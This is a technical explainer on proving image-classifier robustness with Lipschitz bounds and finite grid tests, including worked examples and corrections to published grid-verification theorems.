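# Lipschitz bounds and checking a neural network's robustness on a finite grid

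## Robustness, margins and Lipschitz constants

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to see. The network is robust at an image if no alteration below a stated size changes its answer. Robustness is hard to establish by testing alone, because there are infinitely many possible alterations and a tester can try only finitely many. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Given such a limit, running the network on one input also bounds how much its output can differ at every nearby input.

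### Classifiers and perturbations

A classifier takes in n numbers and outputs a score for each class. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, and each pixel is usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score of class j at input x is f_j(x), and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks then use a formula called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the answer, but it does change the gaps between their values.

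An adversarial example is an input close to the original that the network classifies differently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and constructed such an input for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one set of barely altered photographs, the image-recognition network AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic sign that a network classifies as "go right or straight" and, after a slight change, as "go left or straight".

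A norm measures how close two inputs are by assigning a size to the change between them. The three common norms are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels; the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes); and the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The perturbation region is the set of inputs within distance d of the original in whichever norm the tester chooses.

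Take an image of just two pixels, both at 0.5, and let d = 0.1. The L1 region is a diamond whose corners lie 0.1 from the centre along each axis. The L2 region is a disc of radius 0.1, and the L∞ region is a square with sides of 0.2. The same change can fall inside one region and outside another:

| Change to the two pixels | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size | Regions that contain it (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
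| (0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | all three |
| (0.06, 0.06) | 0.12 | 0.085 | 0.06 | L2 and L∞ |
| (0.09, 0.09) | 0.18 | 0.127 | 0.09 | L∞ only |

With two pixels the disagreement is mild. With 784 pixels, a corner of the L∞ region lies 28d from the centre in L2 and 784d in L1, so a radius quoted without its norm means very little. (A count of how many pixels changed, often written L0, is not a norm, and Wu and colleagues exclude it from their guarantees.)

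### Margin and maximum safe radius

Let c be the class that the network predicts at the original input x. The margin at x is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. If the scores are 2.1, 1.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.5. To follow the margin as the input moves to some other point x′, keep c fixed:

g(x′) = f_c(x′) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x′)

The network's answer is still c wherever g is positive. The scores of the networks considered here vary continuously, so the answer can change only where g reaches zero. Checking robustness therefore means checking that g is positive throughout the perturbation region.

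The margin depends on whether it is measured in raw scores or in probabilities. Softmax turns the scores 2.1, 1.6 and 0.3 into probabilities of about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09, which reduces the gap between the top two from 0.5 to 0.22. Wu and colleagues use such probabilities. Either choice is sound, provided that the margin and the Lipschitz constant belong to the same function. A margin in raw scores combined with a constant for probabilities does not prove robustness.

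The maximum safe radius is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion and distinguish upper bounds on it from lower bounds. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that no closer input is classified differently. Such a proof, for a stated region, is called a certificate. Computing the radius directly is typically a non-convex minimisation problem and therefore intractable, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

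Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified region.

### Lipschitz constants and gradients

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function h on a set S, in a given norm, if

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every x and y in S.

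If L satisfies this condition, so does every larger number, so "the" Lipschitz constant means the smallest L that satisfies it. The constant is global if S is the whole input space and local if S is a specified part of it, such as a perturbation region. The function h(x) = x² has no global constant on the real line because its slope grows without limit. Its constant is 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, and 1.2 from 0.4 to 0.6.

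Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local constants because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant has to cover the steepest transition, even for an input far from it. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the bounds they derived from global constants.

For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant comes from the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input number. A small step δ changes h by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of slope times change. The largest value which that sum can take when δ has size 1 is the dual norm of the gradient. What it amounts to depends on how the step may spend its size:

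- Under L∞, every pixel may move by the full amount at once, so the worst step pushes each one in its harmful direction and the slopes add up. The dual of L∞ is L1.
- Under L1, the pixels share one budget, and the worst step spends all of it on the steepest pixel. The dual of L1 is L∞.
- Under L2, the worst step runs along the gradient itself, and L2 is its own dual.

The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches there. The proof adds up the small changes along the straight line from x to y, so the region must be convex to ensure that the line stays inside it. If a region consists of two separate pieces, and h is 0 on one and 1 on the other, the gradient is zero everywhere in the region even though h changes between the pieces. Norm balls are convex, and remain convex when restricted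 to pixel values between 0 and 1.

Most modern networks are not smooth. They are usually built from ReLUs, which output max(0, z), and a ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at creases, where no gradient exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the gradient rule to this case. At a crease, they replace the gradient with a set containing the limits of gradients at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. (They state the theorem for any open set, but the two-piece example shows that the set must be convex.) The norm of an average never exceeds the largest norm of the vectors averaged, so the creases cannot raise the maximum. *LipBaB* (2021) notes that a search for the largest gradient can therefore skip them.

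A bound on a function's gradient gives a Lipschitz constant only if the function is already known to be Lipschitz. Differentiability almost everywhere is not enough. For example, a step function has gradient zero at every point except the jump, but it has no Lipschitz constant. ReLU networks are Lipschitz because they are continuous and have finitely many linear pieces.

### The certificate from a single test

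Robustness depends on the margin g, and we call a Lipschitz constant K of g a margin constant. The margin is the smallest of the differences f_c − f_j, and if none of them can change faster than K, neither can the smallest. The largest Lipschitz constant among these differences is therefore a valid K. The constant of f_c plus the largest constant among the other scores is also valid and easier to get, but it can be much too large. For example, if two scores both rise with slope 10 as a pixel brightens, their constants sum to 20, while their difference does not change. If the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, with L2 distance on both the input and the output side, then K = √2 · L is also valid. Brau and colleagues give their certificate in this form.

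Now suppose the network has been run once, at x, and the margin there is m. For any other input x′ in the set where K is valid,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − K · ‖x′ − x‖ = m − K · ‖x′ − x‖.

If x′ is closer to x than m/K, the right-hand side is positive and the answer at x′ is still c, so the certified radius is m/K. With m = 0.5 and K = 4, this radius is 0.125. At distance 0.1, the margin is still at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Weng and colleagues picture this bound as a double cone with its tip at the known value of the margin and sides of slope ±K. The graph of the margin has to stay within the cone, and the certified radius is the distance at which the cone's lower edge reaches zero.

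A linear margin illustrates the role of the norm. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at the two-pixel image above, with slope 3 in the first pixel and −4 in the second.

| Distance in | Gradient size in | K | m/K | A nearest change that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞ | 4 | 0.125 | (0, +0.125) |
| L2 | L2 | 5 | 0.100 | (−0.06, +0.08) |
| L∞ | L1 | 7 | 0.071 | (−0.071, +0.071) |

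Here the certified radius equals the maximum safe radius in every row. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that their bound is exact for linear classifiers in general. For a curved function, the certified radius is usually smaller than the maximum safe radius, because K reflects the steepest slope in the region and the slope along the path to the nearest class change may be much gentler.

If K is a local constant, valid only within distance R of x, the guaranteed radius is the smaller of m/K and R. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses the R that makes this radius largest. Suppose m = 0.5 again and the margin constant is 3 within distance 0.1, 4 within 0.2, and 10 within 0.4. The three certified radii are then 0.1, 0.125 and 0.05. The best of the three choices is R = 0.2, because R = 0.1 limits the radius to 0.1, while R = 0.4 includes steeper parts of the function that increase K.

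### Why testing needs a bound

A radius of 0.125 may be too small to cover the perturbation region. If the region has d = 0.2, a single test leaves points at distances between 0.125 and 0.2 undecided, so the obvious next step is to test more points.

Without a Lipschitz constant, testing more points does not help prove robustness. For any finite set of tested inputs and any untested input, some continuous function matches the network's scores at every tested input but has a narrow spike that changes the answer at the untested one. A margin constant K rules out narrow spikes, because the margin cannot fall from m to zero within a distance less than m/K. Random testing does support a statistical claim, although it cannot rule out an adversarial example, which may be a single point. If 10,000 independent random perturbations all leave the answer unchanged, then with 95% confidence fewer than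 about 0.03% of perturbations drawn the same way would change it.

This problem also arises in practice. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For two networks with two hidden layers each, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 caused 100% error on the training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused 0% error on both, and noise at 0.3 caused 5% and 4.3%. A tester who relied on random noise would have judged these networks very robust, although smaller adversarial changes made them misclassify every training image.

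What can a tester conclude about all the inputs in a perturbation region from finitely many runs of the network? What must the tester already know about the network for those runs to prove it?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied bounds for the separate layers to get a global Lipschitz bound. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko used local Lipschitz constants to guarantee robustness for individual inputs. Meanwhile, a group at Oxford, later joined by Liverpool, used discretisation. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues searched a region exhaustively in finite steps. They assumed that the steps were "minimal", meaning that no step passes through a class different from the classes at both its ends, and defended this assumption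 on the grounds that digital images take discrete values. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the group's later papers showed that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee this minimality. In one of those papers, Wu and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid of test points approximates the maximum safe radius with a known error.

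## Why testing a fine enough grid is enough

A test with margin m certifies the ball of radius m/K around the test point. If the balls from several tests together cover the whole perturbation region, the network gives the same answer throughout it. Coverage is easy to confirm with a regular grid, because the grid's spacing determines the largest gap between test points.

### The covering proof

As before, c is the class that the network predicts at the original input x, and g is the margin of c over the other classes. The tester runs the network at finitely many test points with covering radius r, so every point of the region has a test point within distance r. K is a margin constant, valid on a set that contains the region and all the test points. The proof takes three steps:

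1. Take any input x′ in the region. Some test point t lies within distance r of it.
2. The margin changes by at most K times the distance, so g(x′) ≥ g(t) − K·‖x′ − t‖ ≥ g(t) − K·r.
3. If g(t) is greater than K·r, then g(x′) is positive, and the network still answers c at x′.

Since x′ could be anywhere, the condition has to hold at every test point. If the network assigns class c to each one with a margin above K·r, the whole region is safe. K is the only property of the network the proof uses, so the proof also applies to a network whose inner workings the tester cannot see, as long as someone supplies a valid K. Both r and K must refer to the same norm.

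If another class scores highest at a test point inside the region, that point is an adversarial example and the region is unsafe. If class c scores highest at every test point but its margin at some point is K·r or less, the check is inconclusive, and the tester can try again with a finer grid.

Refining the grid settles almost every case eventually. Suppose the test points lie inside the region, and the smallest margin anywhere in the region is 0.1. Then every test margin is at least 0.1, so with K = 4 any grid with r below 0.025 gives a certificate. Now suppose instead that the margin falls to −0.1 somewhere. The test point nearest to that place has a margin of at most −0.1 + 4r, which is negative once r is below 0.025, so the grid exposes an adversarial example. The one case that no refinement is sure to settle is a smallest margin of exactly zero. (The tester does not know the smallest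 margin in advance, and so cannot tell beforehand how fine the grid has to be.)

No proof that relies only on K and the test results can lower the threshold K·r in general. Suppose every test margin equals m, and some point p of the region lies at distance r from its nearest test point. The function that equals m minus K times the distance to the nearest test point has Lipschitz constant K, agrees with every test, and equals m − K·r at p. If m is at most K·r, this value is zero or negative, so the same test results are compatible with both a safe network and an unsafe one. When the test margins differ, a low margin at one test point is acceptable if the larger balls around its neighbours cover the gap it leaves.

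The same reasoning gives a range for the smallest margin in the region. It is at least the smallest test margin minus K·r and, if the test points lie inside the region, at most the smallest test margin. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, prove a general version of this bound for grid search on Lipschitz networks. They want to know how many pixels an attacker must change, whatever the size of each change. For every choice of t pixels, they let those pixels take any value from 0 to 1, hold the rest of the image fixed, and search a grid over the t pixels for the lowest score of the original class. With t = 1, a 28 by 28 image gives 784 one-dimensional grids, each quick to search.

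A grid with few points still needs a valid K. Ruan and colleagues sample 1/ε values per pixel, so a pixel value can be up to ε/2 from the nearest sample. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) lists ε = 0.25 for one set of these experiments on handwritten digits. In L∞ distance, r is then 0.125 and the threshold K·r is K/8. These networks output probabilities, which cannot differ by more than 1, so the uniform test cannot certify anything on this grid unless K is below 8.

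### The covering radius of a grid

Let neighbouring grid points be τ apart along each of n input dimensions. To find a grid point near x′, round each coordinate of x′ to the nearest grid value. No coordinate moves by more than τ/2. The worst case is the centre of a grid cell, where every coordinate moves by exactly τ/2, and the covering radius is the size of that change:

| Norm | Covering radius r | n = 2, τ = 0.1 | n = 784, τ = 0.1 |
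|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 0.071 | 1.4 |
| L1 | n · τ/2 | 0.10 | 39.2 |

These values apply when the tester has tested the rounded point. This is true for an L∞ region whose sides the grid divides evenly. In an L1 or L2 region, the nearest grid point can lie just outside the boundary, so the tester may have to test it too.

K also depends on the norm, which partly offsets the large advantage L∞ appears to have in the table. For the linear margin with slopes 3 and −4 from the earlier two-pixel example, K was 7 in L∞, 5 in L2 and 4 in L1. With τ = 0.1, the threshold K·r is 0.35 in L∞, 0.354 in L2 and 0.4 in L1.

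On a full grid, the L∞ norm never gives a higher threshold than L1 or L2, provided K is the smallest valid constant for each norm. This is because the absolute values of a gradient's n entries add up to at most √n times its Euclidean length, and to at most n times the largest of them. A tester can use L∞ even when the perturbation region is an L2 ball, because the proof does not require the region and the gaps to use the same norm. If only an L2 constant is available, multiplying it by √n gives a valid L∞ constant and leaves the threshold unchanged.

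### The published theorem

The margin condition in this proof replaces the assumption about minimal steps that Huang and colleagues had to make. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, altered pixels in steps of size τ and identified conditions under which a Lipschitz network has no adversarial examples. In their experiments, however, each alteration set a pixel to its highest or lowest value, so they did not test the values in between.

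Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) gave the argument its fullest form, and Wu and colleagues published the journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020. Their aim is to approximate the maximum safe radius, which is more than a yes or no for one region. They use their own vocabulary, most of which has a direct equivalent:

| Published term | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| τ-grid | the points of the region that differ from x by a whole multiple of τ in every dimension |
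| d(k,τ) | twice the covering radius of a full grid in the L_k norm: τ in L∞, √n·τ in L2, n·τ in L1 |
| finite maximum safe radius | the distance from x to the nearest grid point that the network classifies differently |
| misclassification aggregator for a distance β | a test point that, if it keeps class c, guarantees class c at every point within β |
| g | the margin at a grid point, in probabilities, for the class that wins there |
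| ħ and ħ′ | the Lipschitz constant of the winning class and the largest constant among the other classes |

The finite maximum safe radius is the quantity a computer can find, at least in principle, because the grid has finitely many points. The formal definition fixes one wrong class at a time, and the version in the table is the smallest value over all wrong classes. If the network classifies every grid point correctly, the radius is defined to be slightly above d, the radius of the region.

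The theorem has one condition, on the size of the step. At every grid point,

d(k,τ) ≤ 2g / (ħ + ħ′).

If this holds, Wu and colleagues claim that the finite maximum safe radius differs from the true one by at most ½d(k,τ).

Multiplying both sides of the condition by (ħ + ħ′)/2 turns the left-hand side into (ħ + ħ′) · ½d(k,τ) and the right-hand side into the margin. The left-hand side is K·r, where K is the sum of two class constants and r is ½d(k,τ). The published condition is therefore the test from the covering proof, with a K that may be larger than necessary. It also allows the margin to equal K·r, in which case two classes could tie at the edge of a ball. Under this condition, every grid point is a misclassification aggregator for the distance ½d(k,τ).

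The claimed error follows from two inequalities. A misclassified grid point is itself an adversarial example, so the true radius cannot be larger than the finite one. For the other direction, let x* be the nearest adversarial example. Some grid point t lies within ½d(k,τ) of x*. The network must misclassify t too, since otherwise t would guarantee the correct class at x*. By the triangle inequality, t is at most ½d(k,τ) further from x than x* is, so the finite radius exceeds the true one by no more than that. (The published proof has gaps, for instance at the edge of the region, where the nearest grid point may lie outside.)

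The error bound is more useful in some norms than in others. With 784 pixels and τ = 0.01, the claimed error is 0.005 in L∞, 0.14 in L2 and 3.92 in L1. If the nearest misclassified grid point were at L2 distance 0.5, the true radius would lie between 0.36 and 0.5.

Wu explains that a tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to estimate in practice, so the method assumes that some constant exists and works with a chosen τ. The existence of a constant shows that some τ is small enough, but without a guaranteed bound on the constant, the tester cannot check whether the chosen τ is. Wu and colleagues organise the search over the grid as a game between two players. The search gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius whenever it finds an adversarial example, but its lower bound is guaranteed only if τ is small enough.

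### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to analyse by hand shows the whole procedure. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Write u = x₁ − 0.5 and v = x₂ − 0.5. The scores are

score of A = 0.5 + 3·ReLU(u)

score of B = ReLU(−u) + ReLU(v)

The original input is (0.5, 0.5), where A scores 0.5 and B scores 0, so the network classifies it as A with a margin of 0.5. The perturbation region is the L∞ ball of radius 0.2, a square in which u and v each range from −0.2 to 0.2.

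The formula is simple enough that the true answer is easy to find. Raising u above zero only helps A, while lowering u below zero or raising v above zero helps B. The worst point of the square is therefore the corner u = −0.2, v = 0.2, where A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4. The smallest margin is 0.1, so the region is safe. Farther in the same direction, the scores meet at u = −0.25, v = 0.25, so the maximum safe radius is 0.25. A tester who can only run the network and has been given Lipschitz constants for it must reach the same verdict from a finite number of tests.

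In L∞ distance, the constant of a score is the largest sum of its absolute slopes. This is 3 for A, reached where u is positive, and 2 for B, reached where u is negative and v is positive. Their sum, 5, is a valid margin constant, but it is larger than necessary because A and B don't reach their constants at the same point of the square. The margin is steepest where u and v are both positive. Raising u there by a small amount t and lowering v by t raises A by 3t and lowers B by t, so the margin changes by 4t and its exact constant is 4.

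One test at the centre certifies a radius of 0.5/4 = 0.125, or only 0.1 with the looser constant. Neither reaches 0.2, so the tester needs a grid.

Start with the published condition, applied to raw scores, and choose a step that divides 0.2 evenly so that the grid includes the corners of the square. The smallest margin on such a grid is the one at the worst corner, 0.1. In L∞, d(k,τ) is simply τ, so the condition is

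τ ≤ 2 × 0.1 / (3 + 2) = 0.04.

A step of 0.04 gives 11 values on each axis, from −0.2 to 0.2, so the grid has 11 × 11 = 121 points. Its covering radius is 0.02. At the worst corner, the threshold is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, which equals the margin. The published condition allows equality, but the covering proof requires the margin to be strictly greater than the threshold. With the exact Lipschitz constant, the threshold falls to 0.08 and all 121 points pass the strict test.

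Far fewer points will do if the tester places them better. A test point on the edge of the square spends about half its ball on inputs outside the region, and one at a corner about three quarters. Instead, divide the square into 5 × 5 smaller squares with sides of 0.08, and test the centre of each. The values of u and v at the test points are then −0.16, −0.08, 0, 0.08 and 0.16. No point of a small square is more than 0.04 from its centre in L∞ distance, so r = 0.04 and, with K = 4, the margins have to exceed 0.16. The 25 tests give these margins:

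| | u = −0.16 | u = −0.08 | u = 0 | u = 0.08 | u = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| v = 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| v = 0 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| v = −0.08 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| v = −0.16 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The smallest tested margin is 0.18, so the margin is at least 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02 everywhere in the square, and the region is safe. This bound is well below the true minimum of 0.1 because the proof assumes the slope could be as high as 4 around every test point, while the slope near the worst corner is only 2.

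A coarser partition is not enough. With 4 × 4 squares, the covering radius is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2, which exactly equals the margin at the test point nearest the worst corner. With 3 × 3 squares, the threshold rises to 0.267, but the margin at the test point nearest that corner is 0.233. The nine tests therefore do not prove the region safe, even though it is safe and the network classifies all nine points as A.

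The better constant and the better placement both matter. The 25 centres form a τ-grid with τ = 0.08, but they fail the published condition because 2 × 0.18/5 = 0.072, which is less than 0.08. With 5 in place of 4 as the constant, the tester would need 7 × 7 squares, and so 49 tests.

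## The conditions the grid argument needs

The 25 tests in the two-input example prove the region safe only if K is a valid margin constant and the 25 small squares cover the region. The test results cannot establish either of these. Before relying on a grid check, a tester should confirm five things:

1. K is a guaranteed bound, valid on the whole perturbation region and at every test point.
2. K and the covering radius r measure distance in the same norm and between the same kind of inputs.
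3. Every input in the region lies within r of a test point.
4. K limits the same margin that the tester measures, whether in raw scores or in probabilities.
5. At every test point, the margin of class c (the network's answer at x) is strictly greater than K·r.

If any of these fails, an unsafe region can appear safe.

### Constants that do not fit

The two-input network scores A at 0.5 + 3·ReLU(u) and B at ReLU(−u) + ReLU(v). Where u and v are both negative, the margin is 0.5 + u, so its Lipschitz constant in that region is 1. A tester who uses K = 1 everywhere and tests only the centre gets a certified radius of 0.5, but the maximum safe radius is 0.25. At u = −0.3, v = 0.3, which is within the certified radius, the network answers B.

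K is too small if the margins at two test points differ by more than K times the distance between the points. In the table of 25 margins, moving from (0, 0.16) to (0.08, 0.08) raises the margin from 0.34 to 0.66. That is a change of 0.32 over an L∞ distance of 0.08, so no K below 4 is valid. A K that passes this check, such as one estimated from samples, can still be too small.

Mixing norms causes a similar error. The linear margin with value 0.5 and slopes 3 and −4 has an L2 constant of 5. A tester who treats 0.5/5 = 0.1 as an L∞ radius certifies too large a region, because the change (−0.1, +0.1) lowers the margin to −0.2. With 784 pixels, the L∞ constant can be up to 28 times the L2 constant. Using an L∞ constant with L2 or L1 distances is safe, because these are never smaller than the L∞ distance, but it may certify a smaller radius than necessary.

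Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, apply the grid method to video classifiers and leave a gap of this kind. Their grid consists of changes to the optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, but their Lipschitz constants are for changes to the video itself. They note that the relation between the two distances depends on how the flow is extracted, and do not pursue it. A complete proof would need a bound M on how much the video can change per unit of change in the flow. If K is the Lipschitz constant for changes to the video, K·M would then be a valid constant for the grid.

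The choice between scores and probabilities matters just as much. With two classes, softmax turns a raw margin g into a probability margin of tanh(g/2), which changes at most half as fast as g. For the same linear margin in L∞ distance, where the true radius is 0.071, the four combinations give:

| Margin measured in | K taken from | m/K | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores: 0.5 | scores: 7 | 0.071 | valid |
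| probabilities: 0.245 | probabilities: 3.5 | 0.070 | valid |
| scores: 0.5 | probabilities: 3.5 | 0.143 | false certificate |
| probabilities: 0.245 | scores: 7 | 0.035 | valid, but half what it could be |

The combination in the last row is safe with any number of classes, because a probability margin is never more than half the raw margin. Wu and Kwiatkowska use raw scores, unlike the earlier work on images, and say that their method can be adapted to probabilities. To adapt it, a tester must replace the constants as well as the margins.

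### Coverage at the edge of the region

Wu and colleagues state as a lemma that balls of radius r = ½d(k,τ) around the grid points cover the perturbation region. Their grid contains only points inside the region, and with that restriction the lemma is false.

Take two inputs, L2 distance and d = τ, with the original input at (0, 0). Only five grid points lie inside the region: the centre, (±τ, 0) and (0, ±τ). Now consider the point p = (0.707τ, 0.707τ), which lies on the edge of the region. Its distance to (τ, 0) is

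√(0.293² + 0.707²) · τ = 0.765τ,

its distance to (0, τ) is the same, and the other three grid points are farther away. The lemma promises a grid point within √2·τ/2 = 0.707τ, so p is not covered. The published proof places each point of the region in a grid cell and treats all the cell's corners as available test points. Here the corner closest to p is (τ, τ), which is 1.414τ from the centre and so outside the region.

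The gap remains in high dimensions. With 784 inputs, τ = 0.1 and d = 1.87, the point that raises every input by two thirds of a grid step lies inside the region. Its nearest grid point inside the region is 1.52 away, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 1.4.

An adversarial example can lie in such a gap. In the two-input case, let τ = 0.1 and K = 4, so the threshold K·r is 0.283. Suppose the margin at any input is 0.3 minus 4 times the distance to the nearest of the five grid points. This function has Lipschitz constant 4, and all five tests pass because the margin at each grid point is 0.3, which is above the threshold. At p, the margin is 0.3 − 4 × 0.0765 = −0.006, so the network gives a different answer there.

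The fix is to test every grid point within d + r of x. Any input x′ in the region is within r of some grid point t, and by the triangle inequality t is at most d + r from x. In the example, this adds the four points (±0.1, ±0.1), where the margin is −0.1, so the check now correctly fails. K must then also be valid out to distance d + r from x.

If K is valid only inside the region, there are two alternatives:

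- In L2, the tester can move each outside test point to the nearest point of the region and test there. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the L2 distance between them, so the covering radius stays the same. In the example, (0.1, 0.1) moves to p, and the test finds the adversarial example.
- In any norm, the tester can keep the smaller grid and certify only the radius d − r. An input within d − r of x always has its nearest grid point inside the region.

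In L∞, every allowed change is within τ/2 of a grid point if d is a whole multiple of τ. Otherwise, this may not hold. With τ = 0.1 and d = 0.19, the outermost grid value is 0.1, so a change of 0.19 to one input is 0.09 from the nearest grid point, more than the required maximum of 0.05.

Limits on the input range can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose a pixel has value 0.92, τ = 0.1, and values may not exceed 1. The next grid value is 1.02. If the tester drops it, the permitted value 1 is 0.08 from its nearest test value. If the tester instead clips it to 1 and runs the network there, the gap closes. Clipping a test point never moves it farther from any permitted input in any of the three norms, so r does not change, and K has to hold only within the permitted range. Wu and colleagues require altered inputs to stay within the range, but their formal grid contains only points that differ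 from x by whole multiples of τ, which usually excludes the clipped points.

### What the step condition implies

The published step condition, d(k,τ) ≤ 2g/(ħ + ħ′), requires the margin at each grid point to be at least K·r. The margin here belongs to whichever class wins at that grid point, which need not be c. Wu explains that, under this condition, all the inputs in a grid point's ball share its class. Neighbouring balls overlap, however, and this has a consequence that the published theorem does not mention. Suppose the condition holds strictly at every grid point:

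1. Let s and t be neighbouring grid points, τ apart in one dimension. Their midpoint is τ/2 from each of them, and r is at least τ/2 in all three norms, so the midpoint belongs to both balls.
2. Every input in the ball around s has the class of s, and every input in the ball around t has the class of t. The midpoint is in both balls, so s and t have the same class.
3. From any grid point in the region, a path of single steps leads back to x. Each step brings one input value closer to its original value, so the path never leaves the region. By step 2 the class never changes along it, so every grid point has class c.
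4. If the balls cover the region, every input in the region has class c.

The strict condition can therefore hold at every grid point only if the covered region contains no adversarial example. The theorem is meant to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but when the strict condition holds, the finite maximum safe radius takes its default value just above d. A tester can use the condition to prove safety, but not to locate a nearest adversarial example.

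The published condition also allows equality, which creates one exception. Suppose the input is a single number z, A scores 0.6 − 2z and B scores 0.4 + 2z, with x at z = 0 and τ = d = 0.1. A wins by 0.2 at z = 0, and B wins by 0.2 at z = 0.1. Each score has constant 2, so the condition requires τ ≤ 2 × 0.2/(2 + 2) = 0.1, and it holds. The answer changes at z = 0.05, so the theorem's estimate of 0.1 is off by 0.05, exactly the permitted error. This can happen only if the two classes tie at the midpoint. It cannot happen in L1 or L2 with two or more inputs, because the midpoint then lies strictly inside both balls.

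Wu and Kwiatkowska omit the factor 2 from their version of the condition, so they require a margin of at least 2K·r. This requirement is sound but halves the permitted step.

The definition of a misclassification aggregator is weaker than the step condition because it restricts only the balls around correctly classified grid points. The ball around a misclassified grid point can contain any mixture of classes. A region that meets the definition may well contain adversarial examples, and in that case the theorem's error bound is informative.

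The definition is difficult to verify with a Lipschitz constant. The obvious method requires a margin above K·r only at correctly classified grid points. In L∞, this requirement can be met next to an adversarial example. With K = 4 and τ = 0.1, the threshold K·r is 0.2, and the margin can be 0.3 at one grid point and −0.05 at the next. In L2 with four or more inputs, the requirement cannot be met next to an adversarial example, because r = √n·τ/2 is at least τ and a margin above K·r cannot fall to zero within one grid step. All neighbours of a correctly classified grid point are therefore correctly classified too, so every grid point again has class c.

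A separate problem arises because the published definitions fix one wrong class, the target, at a time. The proof starts from an adversarial example of the target class and uses the aggregator property to conclude that a nearby grid point is misclassified. It then treats that point as a member of the target class, although the property allows it to belong to a third class.

For example, suppose the input is a single number z, with x at 0, τ = 0.1 and d = 0.5, and the network assigns class A up to z = 0.06, B from 0.06 to 0.08, and C beyond. Every grid point is an aggregator for the distance 0.05. The nearest input of class B is 0.06 away, but no grid point has class B, so the finite maximum safe radius for target B is just above 0.5. The error is about 0.44, but the lemma's bound is 0.05. The argument does work if the tester counts every wrong class, because it then needs only a misclassified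 grid point, whatever its class.

The edge gap affects the error bound less. An uncovered point lies more than d − r from x, so the claimed error still holds for the distance to the nearest input of any wrong class, apart from the tiny amount that the definition adds to d when no such input is found. But the tester can no longer conclude from correct results at every grid point that the whole region is safe.

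The University of Oxford's record of the 2020 journal version by Wu and colleagues lists no correction. Wu's thesis of the same year repeats the covering lemma, the aggregator definition, the step condition and their proofs without correcting these points.

### Corrected statements

Two statements avoid these problems. In both, g is the margin of class c at every test point, even where the network predicts another class, and K is valid at all the points involved.

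The first is the lower bound from the covering proof, for a fixed region whose every input lies within r of a test point:

smallest margin over the region ≥ smallest margin over the test points − K·r.

If the right-hand side is positive, the region is safe. The pixel-count search of Ruan and colleagues does not fully use this bound. For every choice of t pixels, it finds the lowest score of the original class. It then takes the grid point with the lowest of these scores and checks whether the network still gives the original answer there. If so, the search records that no change to t pixels can alter the answer.

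This procedure does not subtract K·r, so it guarantees nothing about inputs between grid points. It can also miss a misclassified grid point, because a class's lowest score and its lowest margin over the other classes can occur at different points. With four classes, a probability of 0.40 wins if the other three are each 0.20, but a probability of 0.45 loses if another class has 0.55. A guarantee would require finding the lowest margin and subtracting K·r from it.

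The second statement gives a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Say that a test point passes if its margin is greater than K·r, and let D be the distance from x to the nearest grid point that does not pass. Then

maximum safe radius ≥ D − r.

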